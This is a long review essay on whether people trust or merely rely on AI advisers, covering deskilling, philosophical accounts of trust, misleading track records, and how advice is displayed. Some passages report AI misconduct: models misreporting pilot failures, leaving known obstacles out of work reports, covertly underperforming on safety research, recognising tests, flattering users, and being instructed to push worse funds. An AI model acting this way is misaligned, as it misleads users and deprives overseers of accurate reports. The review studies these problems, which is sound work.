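Reliance could also come before need. Someone who uses an AI adviser every day may come to trust it more and practise her own judgement less. She then becomes worse at the task and at checking the advice, so she needs the adviser more. A survey taken at that point would show that dependent users trust their AI, even though their need didn't produce the trust.

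Losing the ability to check could itself raise trust. Suppose the saver's adviser is right on 80 of 100 recommendations. If she spots 15 of its 20 errors, it will seem right 85% of the time. If she gets out of practice and spots only 5, it will seem right 95% of the time. Her trust would rise although the adviser hadn't improved, and she would have no way of telling why.

There is experimental evidence that using AI can weaken people's performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved results at first, but people then did worse without it and gave up more readily. Giving up sooner is partly a loss of willingness, which might return faster than a lost skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative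 AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned, a loss that calculators and search engines had not caused.

Professionals show signs of the same thing. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors' unaided endoscopic diagnoses got worse after repeated use of AI. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes a year-long study of cancer specialists in which Ehsan and colleagues found that immediate gains in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement.

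The evidence that use raises trust is mixed and comes mostly from longitudinal studies. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, whichever version they used. Results were less consistent in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), where programming students used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. After first using it, 49% reported more trust and 17% reported less. After a longer project, 39% reported a further rise and 37% a fall. Longer use gives people more chances to see errors, and wrong code often fails visibly.

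People can also keep using an AI without trusting it more. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that people's sense of being able to do more had a greater effect on their further use of the AI than its errors did.

A 2024 experiment tested whether a period of heavier use has lasting effects. Researchers assigned some participants to have social and emotional conversations with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while others carried on as usual. During that time, the first group reported more attachment to the AI, but neither group reported becoming more dependent on it. Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of the participants a year later and found no significant differences between the groups in attitudes to AI or self-rated dependence. With so few people, they could have missed a moderate effect. Both groups were also free to use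 AI during the year, which would have made them more alike.

Suh and colleagues did find that people with stronger motives for using AI in 2024, such as escape or company, reported more problematic use a year later, meaning use that was hard to control and interfered with their lives. They measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may have had the problem from the start. This kind of dependence also differs from the saver's, because a person who finds it hard to stop using a chatbot can still be able to check what it says.

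Trust and use can also rise together because a third factor increases both. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked to a flattering AI had more performance and moral trust in it and were more likely to say they would use it again. Flattery caused both effects, but a researcher who surveyed the AI's users could easily conclude that dependence had led to trust, or trust to dependence.

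Self-confidence complicates the loop further. By Lee and Moray's rule, people who lose skill should lose confidence and hand over more. But in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to a chatbot made people more confident in their answers (77% on average, compared with 65% without it), even when many of those answers were wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues point to earlier findings that people who search the internet overrate how well they could explain things themselves. If AI users likewise take some of the credit for what the AI knows, their self-confidence could stay high while their skill declines, and they might feel free to overrule the adviser just as they become less able to judge when they should.

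Nobody has yet followed the whole loop. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that long-term studies of trust measure whether people keep relying on AI appropriately, but not whether they can still judge well for themselves. The step from weaker skill to higher trust is the least tested. A researcher could test it by giving one group an AI adviser for several months and another group none. Both groups would then judge an unfamiliar adviser whose record included a fixed number of errors. If the first group noticed fewer of the errors and trusted the new adviser more, lost skill would be a likely cause, since neither group would have had time to get used to that adviser.

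## Is following a proven AI adviser trust, or only reliance?

Suppose the saver's adviser has now picked the better plan in 180 of 200 recommendations, and she puts her money wherever it suggests. She may well trust it by the psychologists' definitions. Many philosophers would say she only relies on it, however good its record, because trust requires something a machine can't provide.

### Betrayal and disappointment

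The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*. One of Baier's examples is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant had overslept one day, they might have felt disappointed but would have had no reason to feel betrayed, because they relied on him without trusting him. His record was nearly perfect, so if Baier is right, a good record doesn't turn reliance into trust.

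Baier thought trust differs from mere reliance because it involves relying on another's goodwill. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) quotes Baier's definition of trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Richard Holton objected in 1994 that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim, so relying on goodwill isn't enough for trust.

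Other philosophers have tried to distinguish trust from reliance by how people respond when someone counts on them. Karen Jones (1996) kept the requirement of goodwill but added that someone who trusts a friend expects him to care that she is counting on him. In Paul Faulkner's account, she thinks he ought to be dependable and expects him to be so for that reason.

Katherine Hawley (2014) thought trust depends on commitments rather than motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* repeats her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and gives you the leftovers. You may come to rely on them, but you can't complain if one day there are none, unless the two of you had agreed to eat together. On this account, the saver can trust a human adviser who doesn't care about her, as long as he has committed to acting in her interests.

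### The argument against trusting machines

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI has none of these ingredients. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) draws the same conclusion about the systems that doctors use. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust an adviser is to rely on it and also to expect it to act out of goodwill, out of concern for the fact that we are counting on it, or because it has made a commitment.
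2. Only something that can care about people, or can take on obligations and answer for breaking them, can act for such reasons.
3. An AI adviser can do neither.
4. So an AI adviser isn't the sort of thing that people can trust. To say that someone trusts it is a category mistake, like saying that a number is heavy.

Ryan defends the third premise by arguing that a machine may imitate concern but feels nothing, so nothing it does matters to it. Ryan also argues that it cannot take the blame when things go wrong, which falls to the people who built or deployed it. Ryan accepts that AI meets three other conditions for trust, since people can have confidence in it, think it competent and be vulnerable to it. Some theorists hold that trust requires only these conditions and a rational prediction. Ryan replies that they are describing reliance, not trust.

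Ryan wrote about "narrow" AI, systems built for specific tasks, and set more general systems aside as speculative. Chatbots now handle a far wider range of tasks, but a more capable system doesn't necessarily care about anyone or answer for its promises. Still, the third premise depends on what machines are like, so it could become false. Jones, whose account Ryan uses, explicitly allowed that people could trust artificial agents if those agents had wills.

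The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. The first premise concerns what the user expects, and a user can expect goodwill from something that has none. If the saver believes that her chatbot cares about her, she has the attitude the premise describes, as the victim of a con artist does. The premises therefore show that such trust is always a mistake, not that nobody has it. Ryan seems to accept this in places, calling trust in AI "misplaced". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that trust can be unwarranted because the conditions necessary for it are missing.

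Even on Ryan's view, the saver can trust the company behind the software. Ryan gives the example of the auction site eBay, whose users rely on its algorithms but trust the firm to deal fairly with them. If the saver's adviser recommended plan B to earn its owner a commission, she could feel betrayed by the owner. Ryan worries that, in practice, talk of trustworthy AI moves the blame from the owner to the software.

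### Trust without goodwill

The most direct reply is to reject the first premise. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that people can have a distinctive form of trust in objects. A climber who trusts her rope is disposed to take it for granted that the rope will hold, and to brush the question aside if it comes up. Similarly, someone who trusts an online calendar simply goes to the appointments it lists.

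On this view, trust is different from a high estimate of reliability. Two savers could both think the adviser has a 90% chance of being right next time. If one still asks herself each time whether to believe it and the other no longer does, only the second has the unquestioning attitude.

But Kant's neighbours presumably set their clocks by him without questioning it, so on this account they trusted him after all. People can also seem to trust someone while checking on them or taking precautions. A parent may trust a teenager with the car and still buy extra insurance, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A saver who reads the small print only because a lot of money is at stake may think as highly of her adviser as one who doesn't read it.

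Philip Nickel's 2022 account of trust in medical AI keeps more of the moral element. A doctor trusts a diagnostic system if she lets it decide something important and thinks it ought to do its job properly. If it fails, she blames its designers. A critic can reply that she therefore trusted the designers rather than the system.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in an AI by the user's vulnerability and her expectation that the system will keep to some explicit or implicit "contract". The definition doesn't require goodwill. The saver's contract might be that the adviser will keep being right about nine times in ten. One merit of this definition is that she has to specify what she trusts the system to do. Ryan would presumably call this kind of trust reliance.

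Ferrario proposes treating trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees, rather than as an alternative to reliance. The less effort a user spends monitoring an AI that she appropriately relies on, or the more confidence she has in its reliability, the more she trusts it. On this view, all reliance involves some trust.

The table shows how the accounts would describe three savers who all follow the same adviser.

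| The saver | Ryan | Nguyen | Ferrario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks every recommendation | Relies | Relies | Relies, with little trust |
| Never questions it, and thinks of it as a tool | Relies | Trusts | Relies, with much trust |
| Never questions it, and believes it cares about her | Trusts by mistake | Trusts | Relies, with much trust |

Ferrario's proposal suits experiments, because researchers can measure monitoring. But people also monitor less when checking becomes harder, and a researcher who measured trust by monitoring alone would mistake this for greater trust.

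Ferrario finds it "somewhat disheartening" that the debate was still going on at the end of 2025. Philosophers have reached no consensus, and reviews of the experiments have found no consistent body of evidence. Ferrario thinks this puts a burden on both sides. Applying a theory of trust between people to machines needs justification, especially since no such theory covers every case between people. For example, a small child trusts a parent without working out the odds, while colleagues may trust one another's competence without thinking much about goodwill.

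One way to reconcile these views is to accept two senses of "trust". Faulkner distinguishes *predictive trust*, which is reliance plus a belief that the other party will do what they are relied on to do, from *affective trust*, which adds the expectation that they will do it because they ought to. Only affective trust can be betrayed. The saver could then have predictive trust in her adviser, and the remaining dispute would be over which sense should be called simply "trust".

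Whether following an AI adviser counts as trust or only reliance matters partly because it also determines whether people can distrust the adviser. On Hawley's account, to distrust someone is to think that they have a commitment but not rely on them to keep it. If a chatbot, like a chair, has no commitments, a user who suspects that it is steering her towards certain products can't properly say that she distrusts it, only that she doesn't rely on it. She can still say that she distrusts the company, but she may not know which company is responsible, or whether anyone intended the steering.

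### Do known odds leave room for trust?

A different argument applies only to advisers with a known record. If the saver knows that her adviser is right 90% of the time, she can treat each recommendation as a bet at known odds, like a bet at roulette, which doesn't require trust. On this argument, the better she knows the record, the less she needs to trust the adviser.

Ryan draws on Onora O'Neill, who makes a similar contrast between trust and judgements of reliability. Competent people who see the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but they needn't agree about whether to trust that person. Trust can fall short of the record or go beyond it, as when countries sign peace treaties with enemies who have broken their word before.

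A track record never gives her certainty. Even if she knew the adviser's success rate was exactly 90%, there would be a 65% chance of at least one bad recommendation in the next ten, and she wouldn't know which. But this uncertainty can't be enough to make her reliance trust, since a roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land either.

A better reply is that the record is weak evidence of motive. The company behind the adviser could begin taking commissions tomorrow, whereas a roulette wheel can't start working for somebody else. Defenders of the argument can answer that this is only one more thing to predict. If the saver thinks there is a 5% chance that the company has begun steering clients to the worse plan, she can lower her estimate for the next recommendation from 90% to about 86%. But she can't turn her view that the company *owes* her honest advice into a probability. Affective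 trust rests on that expectation, and a known record doesn't remove it.

Nguyen's account suggests instead that a good record may lead a user to stop questioning. The saver might watch the adviser closely for 50 recommendations, find little wrong and then stop watching. In that case prediction has led to trust rather than replaced it.

The argument also implies that a woman whose husband has proved reliable over 40 years of marriage can trust strangers but not him, which nobody believes. If she trusts him and only relies on her adviser, the difference can't be that she knows the adviser's record. It has to be something about goodwill or commitment, which brings us back to Ryan's original argument.

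Known records do bring out one difference between trust and reliance, though. Faulkner suggests that you don't really trust someone if you believe in them only when you have evidence. Many people would admire someone who stood by a friend suspected of theft by the police, but a saver who stood by her AI adviser after learning that it kept misjudging pensions would be foolish. Researchers want trust in AI to be calibrated, so that it follows the evidence closely, but by Faulkner's standard, perfectly calibrated trust looks a lot like reliance.

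People can also trust someone in order to make them more trustworthy, as when parents leave a teenager in charge of the house. The saver has no such reason to follow a poor adviser, since her trust won't motivate it to improve.

### When a coin replaces a person

Experiments suggest that people don't treat trusting another person as an ordinary bet. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe a version of the trust game in which a participant can keep $5 or hand it to an anonymous partner. If handed over, the $5 becomes $20, and the partner either returns $10 or keeps everything.

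In two early studies, participants estimated, on average, a 45% and a 59% chance that their partner would return the money. They wanted a 62% and a 75% chance of winning before they would gamble $5 to win $10 in a lottery. By their own figures, only 30% should have handed the money over, but 64% and 56% did.

In a later experiment, some partners had to flip a coin instead of choosing. This slightly improved the participants' odds, but the share who handed over the money fell from 67% to 44%. Participants also thought it less rude to keep the $5 when a coin would decide. Dunning and colleagues conclude that people trust strangers partly because refusing would insult the stranger's character.

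This result is the opposite of betrayal aversion, which led people to demand better odds from a person than from chance. But participants in the betrayal aversion experiment named the odds they would accept, whereas participants here had to accept or refuse a particular person, which may make a refusal feel ruder.

The coin also made the odds exactly known and took away the partner's choice at the same time. To test whether known odds alone weaken trust, an experimenter could leave the choice with the partner and show participants how often that partner had returned the money before. If the explanation about rudeness is right, people should feel less pressure to follow an AI adviser than a human one with the same record, since most probably don't worry about insulting software. This is only a prediction, because none of these experiments involved an AI.

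### Does "I trust the AI" sound natural?

The way people ordinarily speak may be evidence that the idea of trusting AI is coherent. Everett and colleagues describe a 2026 preprint by Landes, Claessens and Everett in which participants said that "I trust the AI" makes sense and sounds natural, unlike "I trust the moon" or "I trust the number five". Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that people think AI, like other social agents, can have good intentions and earn trust.

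The comparison rather favors the AI, because the moon and the number five don't do jobs for anybody. "I trust my calculator" would be a harder test. If that sounds as natural as "I trust the AI", people may use "trust" for anything they depend on to work, whether or not they think it has intentions. It would also help to ask whether "The AI betrayed me" sounds natural, since Baier distinguished trust from reliance by the possibility of betrayal.

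Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) studied the question through behaviour in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 people how capable they thought a language model was of consciousness and other mental states, then had them make decisions they could revise after advice from a language model. Participants who thought the model more intelligent took much more of its advice. Those who thought it more conscious did not, and those who thought it more capable of experiences such as emotions took less.

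So people don't seem to need to think an adviser has feelings before they follow it. This fits Ryan's view that they are relying on it, but taking advice measures only reliance, so the result doesn't show that they lack the richer kind of trust. The results are also correlations, so they don't show that changing people's beliefs about a model's mind would change how they use its advice.

Ryan's worry about blame is easier to test. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge three scenarios about AI that assists drivers. On five-point scales, the groups gave almost equal ratings for how accountable the AI was (3.47 for "trustworthy" and 3.53 for "reliable") and how much blame it deserved (3.50 and 3.52). The results rule out an effect of more than about 0.2 points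 in either direction. However, participants rated the AI, and Ryan's worry is about how much people blame the company.

The label did affect answers to two of the eight questions about attitudes. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more that automotive AI cares about our well-being ($p = 0.003$) and that it would be easy to learn to use ($p = 0.048$). With eight questions, a result as weak as the one about ease of use could easily turn up by chance. The result about caring is stronger, but these participants had read that trustworthy systems "should care about ethical norms" and may have been repeating it. Dorsch and Deroy conclude that companies and regulators would lose nothing by saying "reliable" instead of "trustworthy".

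### Performance trust and moral trust

Performance trust is trust in a system's ability, and it resembles Faulkner's predictive trust. Moral trust, which is trust in the system's honesty and good intentions, is closer to what Baier meant by trust. If people hold both attitudes towards machines, and can hold one without the other, they may be doing more than predicting reliability, whatever we call it.

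One questionnaire, by Malle and Ullman, measures performance and morality separately, with two groups of items for each. The performance items include descriptions such as "skilled", and the morality items include "authentic" and "has integrity". Everett and colleagues report a preprint on trust in 20 AI systems. Performance and morality were both associated with higher overall trust, but performance mattered more for systems such as Google Maps, and morality mattered more for systems such as autonomous killer drones. This difference would be hard to explain if people only had a general liking or dislike for each system.

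A system can also perform well without being seen as moral. Autonomous weapons could be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they consider the weapons less moral.

It is less clear whom these moral judgements are about. Someone who says that a killer drone lacks integrity may mean that the army shouldn't use it, and someone who calls a chatbot insincere may be thinking of the company that trained it. Everett and colleagues hold that moral trust depends on people treating the AI itself as a moral agent, but questionnaire ratings don't establish that people treat it that way. A researcher could find out more by describing the same system as the product of an honest company or a dishonest one. If moral trust depended only on the company's reputation, people would be judging the company, as Ryan thinks they should.

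### Why the data can't settle the question

Everett and colleagues distinguish the philosophical question from the psychological one. Even if a machine can't take part in a relationship of trust, people may still treat it as though it could. Ryan can accept every result above and reply that the participants were speaking loosely or were mistaken about AI, because how people use the word "trust" doesn't settle whether a machine can take part in such a relationship.

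The comparison isn't perfect, because zoologists could examine a whale, whereas "trust" has no meaning apart from how people use and explain it. Evidence about usage therefore counts against the claim that trust in AI makes no sense in ordinary language. It counts much less against the claim that people *should* keep the word for those who can betray them.

Researchers can't settle whether this is trust or reliance by measuring trust more carefully, because they need an account of trust before they can choose a measure. Those who follow Nguyen would check whether people stop questioning the adviser, while those who follow Baier would ask whether people would feel betrayed if it failed them. A saver who never questions her adviser but thinks of it as a tool would count as trusting it on Nguyen's test but not on Baier's, and no further facts about her would show which test is right.

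## When does a good record mislead?

Whether the saver trusts her adviser or only relies on it, she uses its record to predict how good its next recommendation will be. That works only if the next question resembles the earlier ones, the same system answers it, and the company behind the system still has the same aims. If any of these changes, an accurate record can mislead her.

### Rare cases

Suppose four fifths of customers' questions are about ordinary savings plans, where the adviser is right 98% of the time. The other fifth are about pensions, where it is right 58% of the time. Its overall success rate is

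$$0.8 \times 0.98 + 0.2 \times 0.58 = 0.90$$

The company can truthfully advertise 90%, but a customer who asks only about pensions and chooses between two options gets advice little better than a coin toss. If the saver asks more about pensions as she nears retirement, her adviser will be wrong more often, even though it hasn't changed.

About four of her own 20 recommendations would have been about pensions, and both errors were probably among them. If so, the counting rule gives an estimate of 3/6, or 50%, for pensions and 17/18, or 94%, for savings plans. Four cases are too few for a firm estimate, but her overall estimate of 86% is too high for pensions and too low for savings plans.

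She can also use the sorted record to decide when to follow the adviser. If she always follows it, she gets 90 answers in 100 right. If her own judgment is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question, she gets about 92 right by following the adviser on savings plans and deciding about pensions herself.

### Benchmarks and real work

Published test scores can hide the same kind of difference. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch's own work, graded by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Astra scored 65% on average, 17 points below Fable, and neither model met the full standard on any task.

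A user who knew only the index would have had no reason to prefer either model. Part of the explanation may be the kind of task that benchmarks contain. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three benchmarks built to resemble paid work and found their tasks well defined and relatively self-contained, which real work often is not. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of Epoch's tests, found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

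Fable isn't necessarily the better model for everyone, because all of these tasks came from one research organisation. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable in OpenAI's results on a different test of professional work, although Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. Both tests measured how well models do a job, not how well they advise someone else.

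A record can also fail to carry over to new tasks of the same general kind. Mercor, which supplies data for training and testing AI, publishes an extended version of GDPval, a public benchmark of professional work. Of the top five models on the extended version, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 65.3%, but lowest on the original, with 78.6%. Grok 4.6 scored highest of the five on the original, with 86.0%, but only 61.8% on the extended version. Harder tasks could explain why all five scores fell, but difficulty alone would not explain why the order changed. Developers may have trained some of the models to do well on the public test, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student to the exam.

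### After an update

Suppose the saver has learned to follow her adviser on savings plans and to decide about pensions herself. The company then releases a new version that is right 92% of the time on both. Its overall accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%, but her results get worse if she keeps to her old habit:

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser right on savings plans | 98% | 92% |
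| Adviser right on pensions | 58% | 92% |
| Adviser right overall | 90% | 92% |
| Saver right, following it on savings plans only | 92% | 88% |

The new version makes more errors on the questions where she had learned not to check, and she ignores it on the questions where it has improved. Bansal and colleagues described this problem in 2019, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, for systems much simpler than today's chatbots. They showed that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the people who work with it less accurate. To measure the risk, they proposed a compatibility score:

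$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

If an update raises accuracy from 90 cases in 100 to 92, the new version might get all 90 of the old successes right, which is a compatibility of 100%. It could also reach 92 by getting only 82 of them right, plus the ten that the old version got wrong, which is a compatibility of 91%. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates, and proposed penalising new errors during training.

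An update can also change how a system reports on its work. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the professional-work test that IBTimes UK describes. But Zvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Someone who learned from the old version that a report without caveats meant no problems would now be wrong more often, even though the new version does better work on average.

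A model's performance can change without any update to the model, because the software around it controls what information and tools it can use. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test of errands such as handling email and paying bills. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56% of the time in one software environment and 38.1% in another. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in the first environment but lost to it in the second. A bank that puts a well-tested model into its own app therefore can't assume the model's record still applies.

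How much weight the saver should give the old record after an update depends on how much the company changed the adviser, which she may have no way of knowing. Suppose the old version was right in 180 of 200 recommendations, and the new one has been right in six of its first ten. If she counts every old case in full, her estimate of the new version's reliability is 186/210, or 89%. If she treats the old record as worth only 20 cases, her estimate is 24/30, or 80%.

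### The same model with a different aim

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg's fund experiment shows how much an adviser's aim can matter. Each investor chose how much to pay into a savings plan in each of six periods, from 15 to 100 units of play money that was later converted into pounds. The investor then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units on each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

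The funds seem to involve a trade-off, but for any given payment $x$ one of them is better however the market moves. The index multiplies both investments by the same amount, so only the fees matter. Fund A is better when

$$(x-2)\times 0.91 > (x-6)\times 0.97$$

which is true for payments below about 66.7. Someone who pays in 50 units per period should choose A, and someone who pays in 100 should choose B.

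The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. When the researchers neutrally asked the model to identify the better fund for 1,000 randomly drawn payments, it was right 99% of the time. In the experiment, they instructed it to promote one fund, chosen at random, and didn't tell investors about the instruction. In a second version, they introduced the chatbot as the bank's own and told investors that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund the investor chose. Other investors consulted a human adviser who earned a commission if they chose a particular fund.

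| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Untrained person | 80% | 49% |
| Financial professional | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund, so each kind of adviser helped or did harm depending on which fund it promoted. Most investors sent the chatbot no more than a few messages.

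The experiment shows how an accurate track record could mislead investors. If the bank had advertised that its model picked the better fund in 99% of tests, the figure would have been accurate but useless to an investor whose chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund. Investors saw no track record, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have used one.

Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who still chose the better one was 0.8 percentage points higher for the bank's chatbot than for the neutral one. The margin of error was about eight points either way, so the warning may have helped a little. The warning was also vague. Investors did not learn how large the bonus was or which fund earned it, so they could not simply discount advice to buy one of the funds. A sensible response would have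 been to ignore the recommendation and check the arithmetic, but that is hard for someone who needs advice.

The experiment is less clear about whether financial knowledge protects people. Among investors who paid in at least 67 units, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one. This group had higher financial literacy on average, and University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) concludes that AI can mislead even financially capable people. But Greubel and colleagues point out that investors may have just picked the fund with the lower management fee. That fund was the better choice for everyone in this group but the worse one for everyone who paid in less, and only 28% of those who paid in less chose well without advice. So some of the people the chatbot misled might have chosen well without it only by luck,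 rather than through financial knowledge.

### Honest advice as an investment

In the fund experiment, chance determined what the chatbot promoted. A company could instead choose when to change its adviser's aim, and might wait until customers relied on it. *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), by the economist Joel Sobel, analyses this kind of strategy. In the model, an adviser who knows the right answer advises the same person repeatedly. The adviser is either a friend, who shares the person's interests, or an enemy, who gains when the person loses. The person doesn't know which, but learns after each decision whether the advice was true. A lie exposes the adviser as an enemy, and the person then stops listening.

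A simplified version with two decisions shows why an enemy may begin by being honest. Suppose the company behind the saver's adviser gains whatever she loses and loses whatever she gains. If it misleads her on a first decision worth $x_1$, it gains $x_1$ but has no further influence. If it advises her honestly, it loses $x_1$ but can mislead her on a later decision worth $x_2$, provided she is still a customer, which has probability $\delta$. Honesty pays at first if

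$$\delta x_2 - x_1 > x_1, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta x_2 > 2x_1$$

With £50 at stake now and £50,000 later, an enemy should start with honest advice if there is more than a 0.2% chance that the saver will stay.

A friend would also have given honest advice on the small decisions, so those decisions tell her nothing about which kind of company she is dealing with. If she began by thinking there was a 20% chance that the company was an enemy, she should still think so after 18 successes in 20. Suppose the system identifies the better plan 90% of the time, and an enemy would recommend whichever plan the system thinks is worse. The chance that the £50,000 recommendation is right is then

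$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

Honest advice is a better reason for moral trust when an enemy would have gained a lot by lying. In Sobel's full model, an enemy may lie before the last decision if enough is at stake, so an adviser earns more credibility by staying honest on an important decision than on a trivial one.

Real advisers also make mistakes, so users struggle to tell whether a bad recommendation is an honest error or an attempt to mislead. This makes an enemy harder to expose. A company could therefore mislead the saver occasionally and keep most of its credibility.

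Jones and colleagues' third experiment came close to the strategy in Sobel's model, although they were not testing that model. Students who had learned that their adviser was right four times in a row accepted its false fifth argument far more often than students whose adviser had been wrong each time. But the students had little at stake, and the researchers fixed the adviser's behaviour in advance. The result shows that an adviser could exploit a good record in this way, but it is not evidence that any company does so.

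A system's effort can also depend on a task's purpose. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 report that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks framed as AI capabilities research.

### Records that would reveal the difference

A record can show differences between tasks only if it lists results for each kind of task separately and includes enough of the rare ones. A tester would need around 94 pension questions to estimate the 58% success rate on pensions to within about ten percentage points. Getting that many by drawing at random from everything customers ask would take about 470 questions. The tester could use fewer by deliberately picking extra pension questions and reporting them separately.

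To account for updates, each entry needs to list the version of the model and the software it ran in. The company could also run the old and new versions on the same questions and publish the ones that only the old version got right. A customer could then see whether the new errors are in areas she has stopped checking.

Differences in aims are harder to find because an average can hide them too. Suppose the saver's adviser is right 98% of the time when its owner has nothing to gain and 58% of the time when its owner earns a commission. If one question in five involves a commission, its overall record is again 90%. An auditor could test for this by asking each question twice, changing only whether the owner earns a commission on plan B. If the adviser recommended plan B much more often when there was a commission, that would be evidence of bias, even if the auditor didn't know which plan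 was better. An auditor can test for differences in effort the same way, by giving the system pairs of tasks that are identical except for their stated purpose.

These audits would need to include high-stakes decisions, since Sobel's model predicts honest advice when the stakes are low. They would also need to look like ordinary use, because a system that behaves differently in tests could get a better record than it deserves, even from a carefully designed audit. According to Zvi's post on GPT-6.2, OpenAI reported that the new model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested.

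Herweg, quoted by the University of Bayreuth, argues that companies should be required to keep AI advice in line with customers' interests, and that monitoring and audits should check that they do. One audit would not be enough, because a company can change a chatbot's instructions in a minute without changing the model.

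## What helps users follow an AI adviser when it is right and not when it is wrong?

If the saver's adviser is right about savings plans 98% of the time, she can't tell from its record which two recommendations in a hundred are bad, even if the record is accurate and up to date. Designers have tried to help with confidence scores, explanations, delays and other features, and often judge them by whether users come to trust the AI more. A more useful test is whether users get better at telling right advice from wrong.

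If a feature helps users tell right advice from wrong, it should widen the gap between the share of right advice they follow and the share of wrong advice they follow. A feature that raises these shares from 70% and 60% to 80% and 70% leaves the gap at 10 percentage points. It hasn't helped users spot errors, although it will still raise their accuracy if the AI is usually right.

### Confidence for each case

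If the screen showed how likely each recommendation was to be right, the saver would know to prefer her own judgement on pensions. The figures need to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of recommendations marked "80%" turn out to be right.

Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibrating a model's probabilities changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 people each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played bank officers, who rated how likely they were to approve a loan before and after seeing a model's estimate of the chance that the borrower would repay. Calibration did not detectably change people's trust or how closely their decisions tracked the predictions. However, the original figures were off by only about 9 percentage points on average for rain and 6 for loans, which left users little to notice, and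 each version had only 30 or 35 users.

The researchers also tried distorting the calibrated figures on purpose. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A standard formula for the weight people give to a stated probability $p$ is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

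With $\gamma = 0.71$, the value the researchers used, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. A display therefore has to show roughly 90% to make people act as if the chance were 80%. Correcting the displayed figures this way made people's decisions follow the predictions significantly more closely than calibration alone did. Trust ratings again stayed about the same.

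Nizri and colleagues measured how closely people followed the predictions, but not whether they cancelled on the right days or approved the right loans. The corrected probabilities also wouldn't match an honest track record. A user who kept a tally would find that forecasts marked "90%" came true about 80% of the time, and might conclude that the system was overconfident.

Users most need confidence scores when they disagree with the adviser, but the scores may be least informative then. In the quiz tournaments reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams drawn from 23 experienced players answered a question, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. In one case, a system with 93% confidence gave the wrong chemical element, while one with 87% confidence gave the right one. When the humans and the AI disagreed,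 using the AI's confidence to decide between them worked little better than chance.

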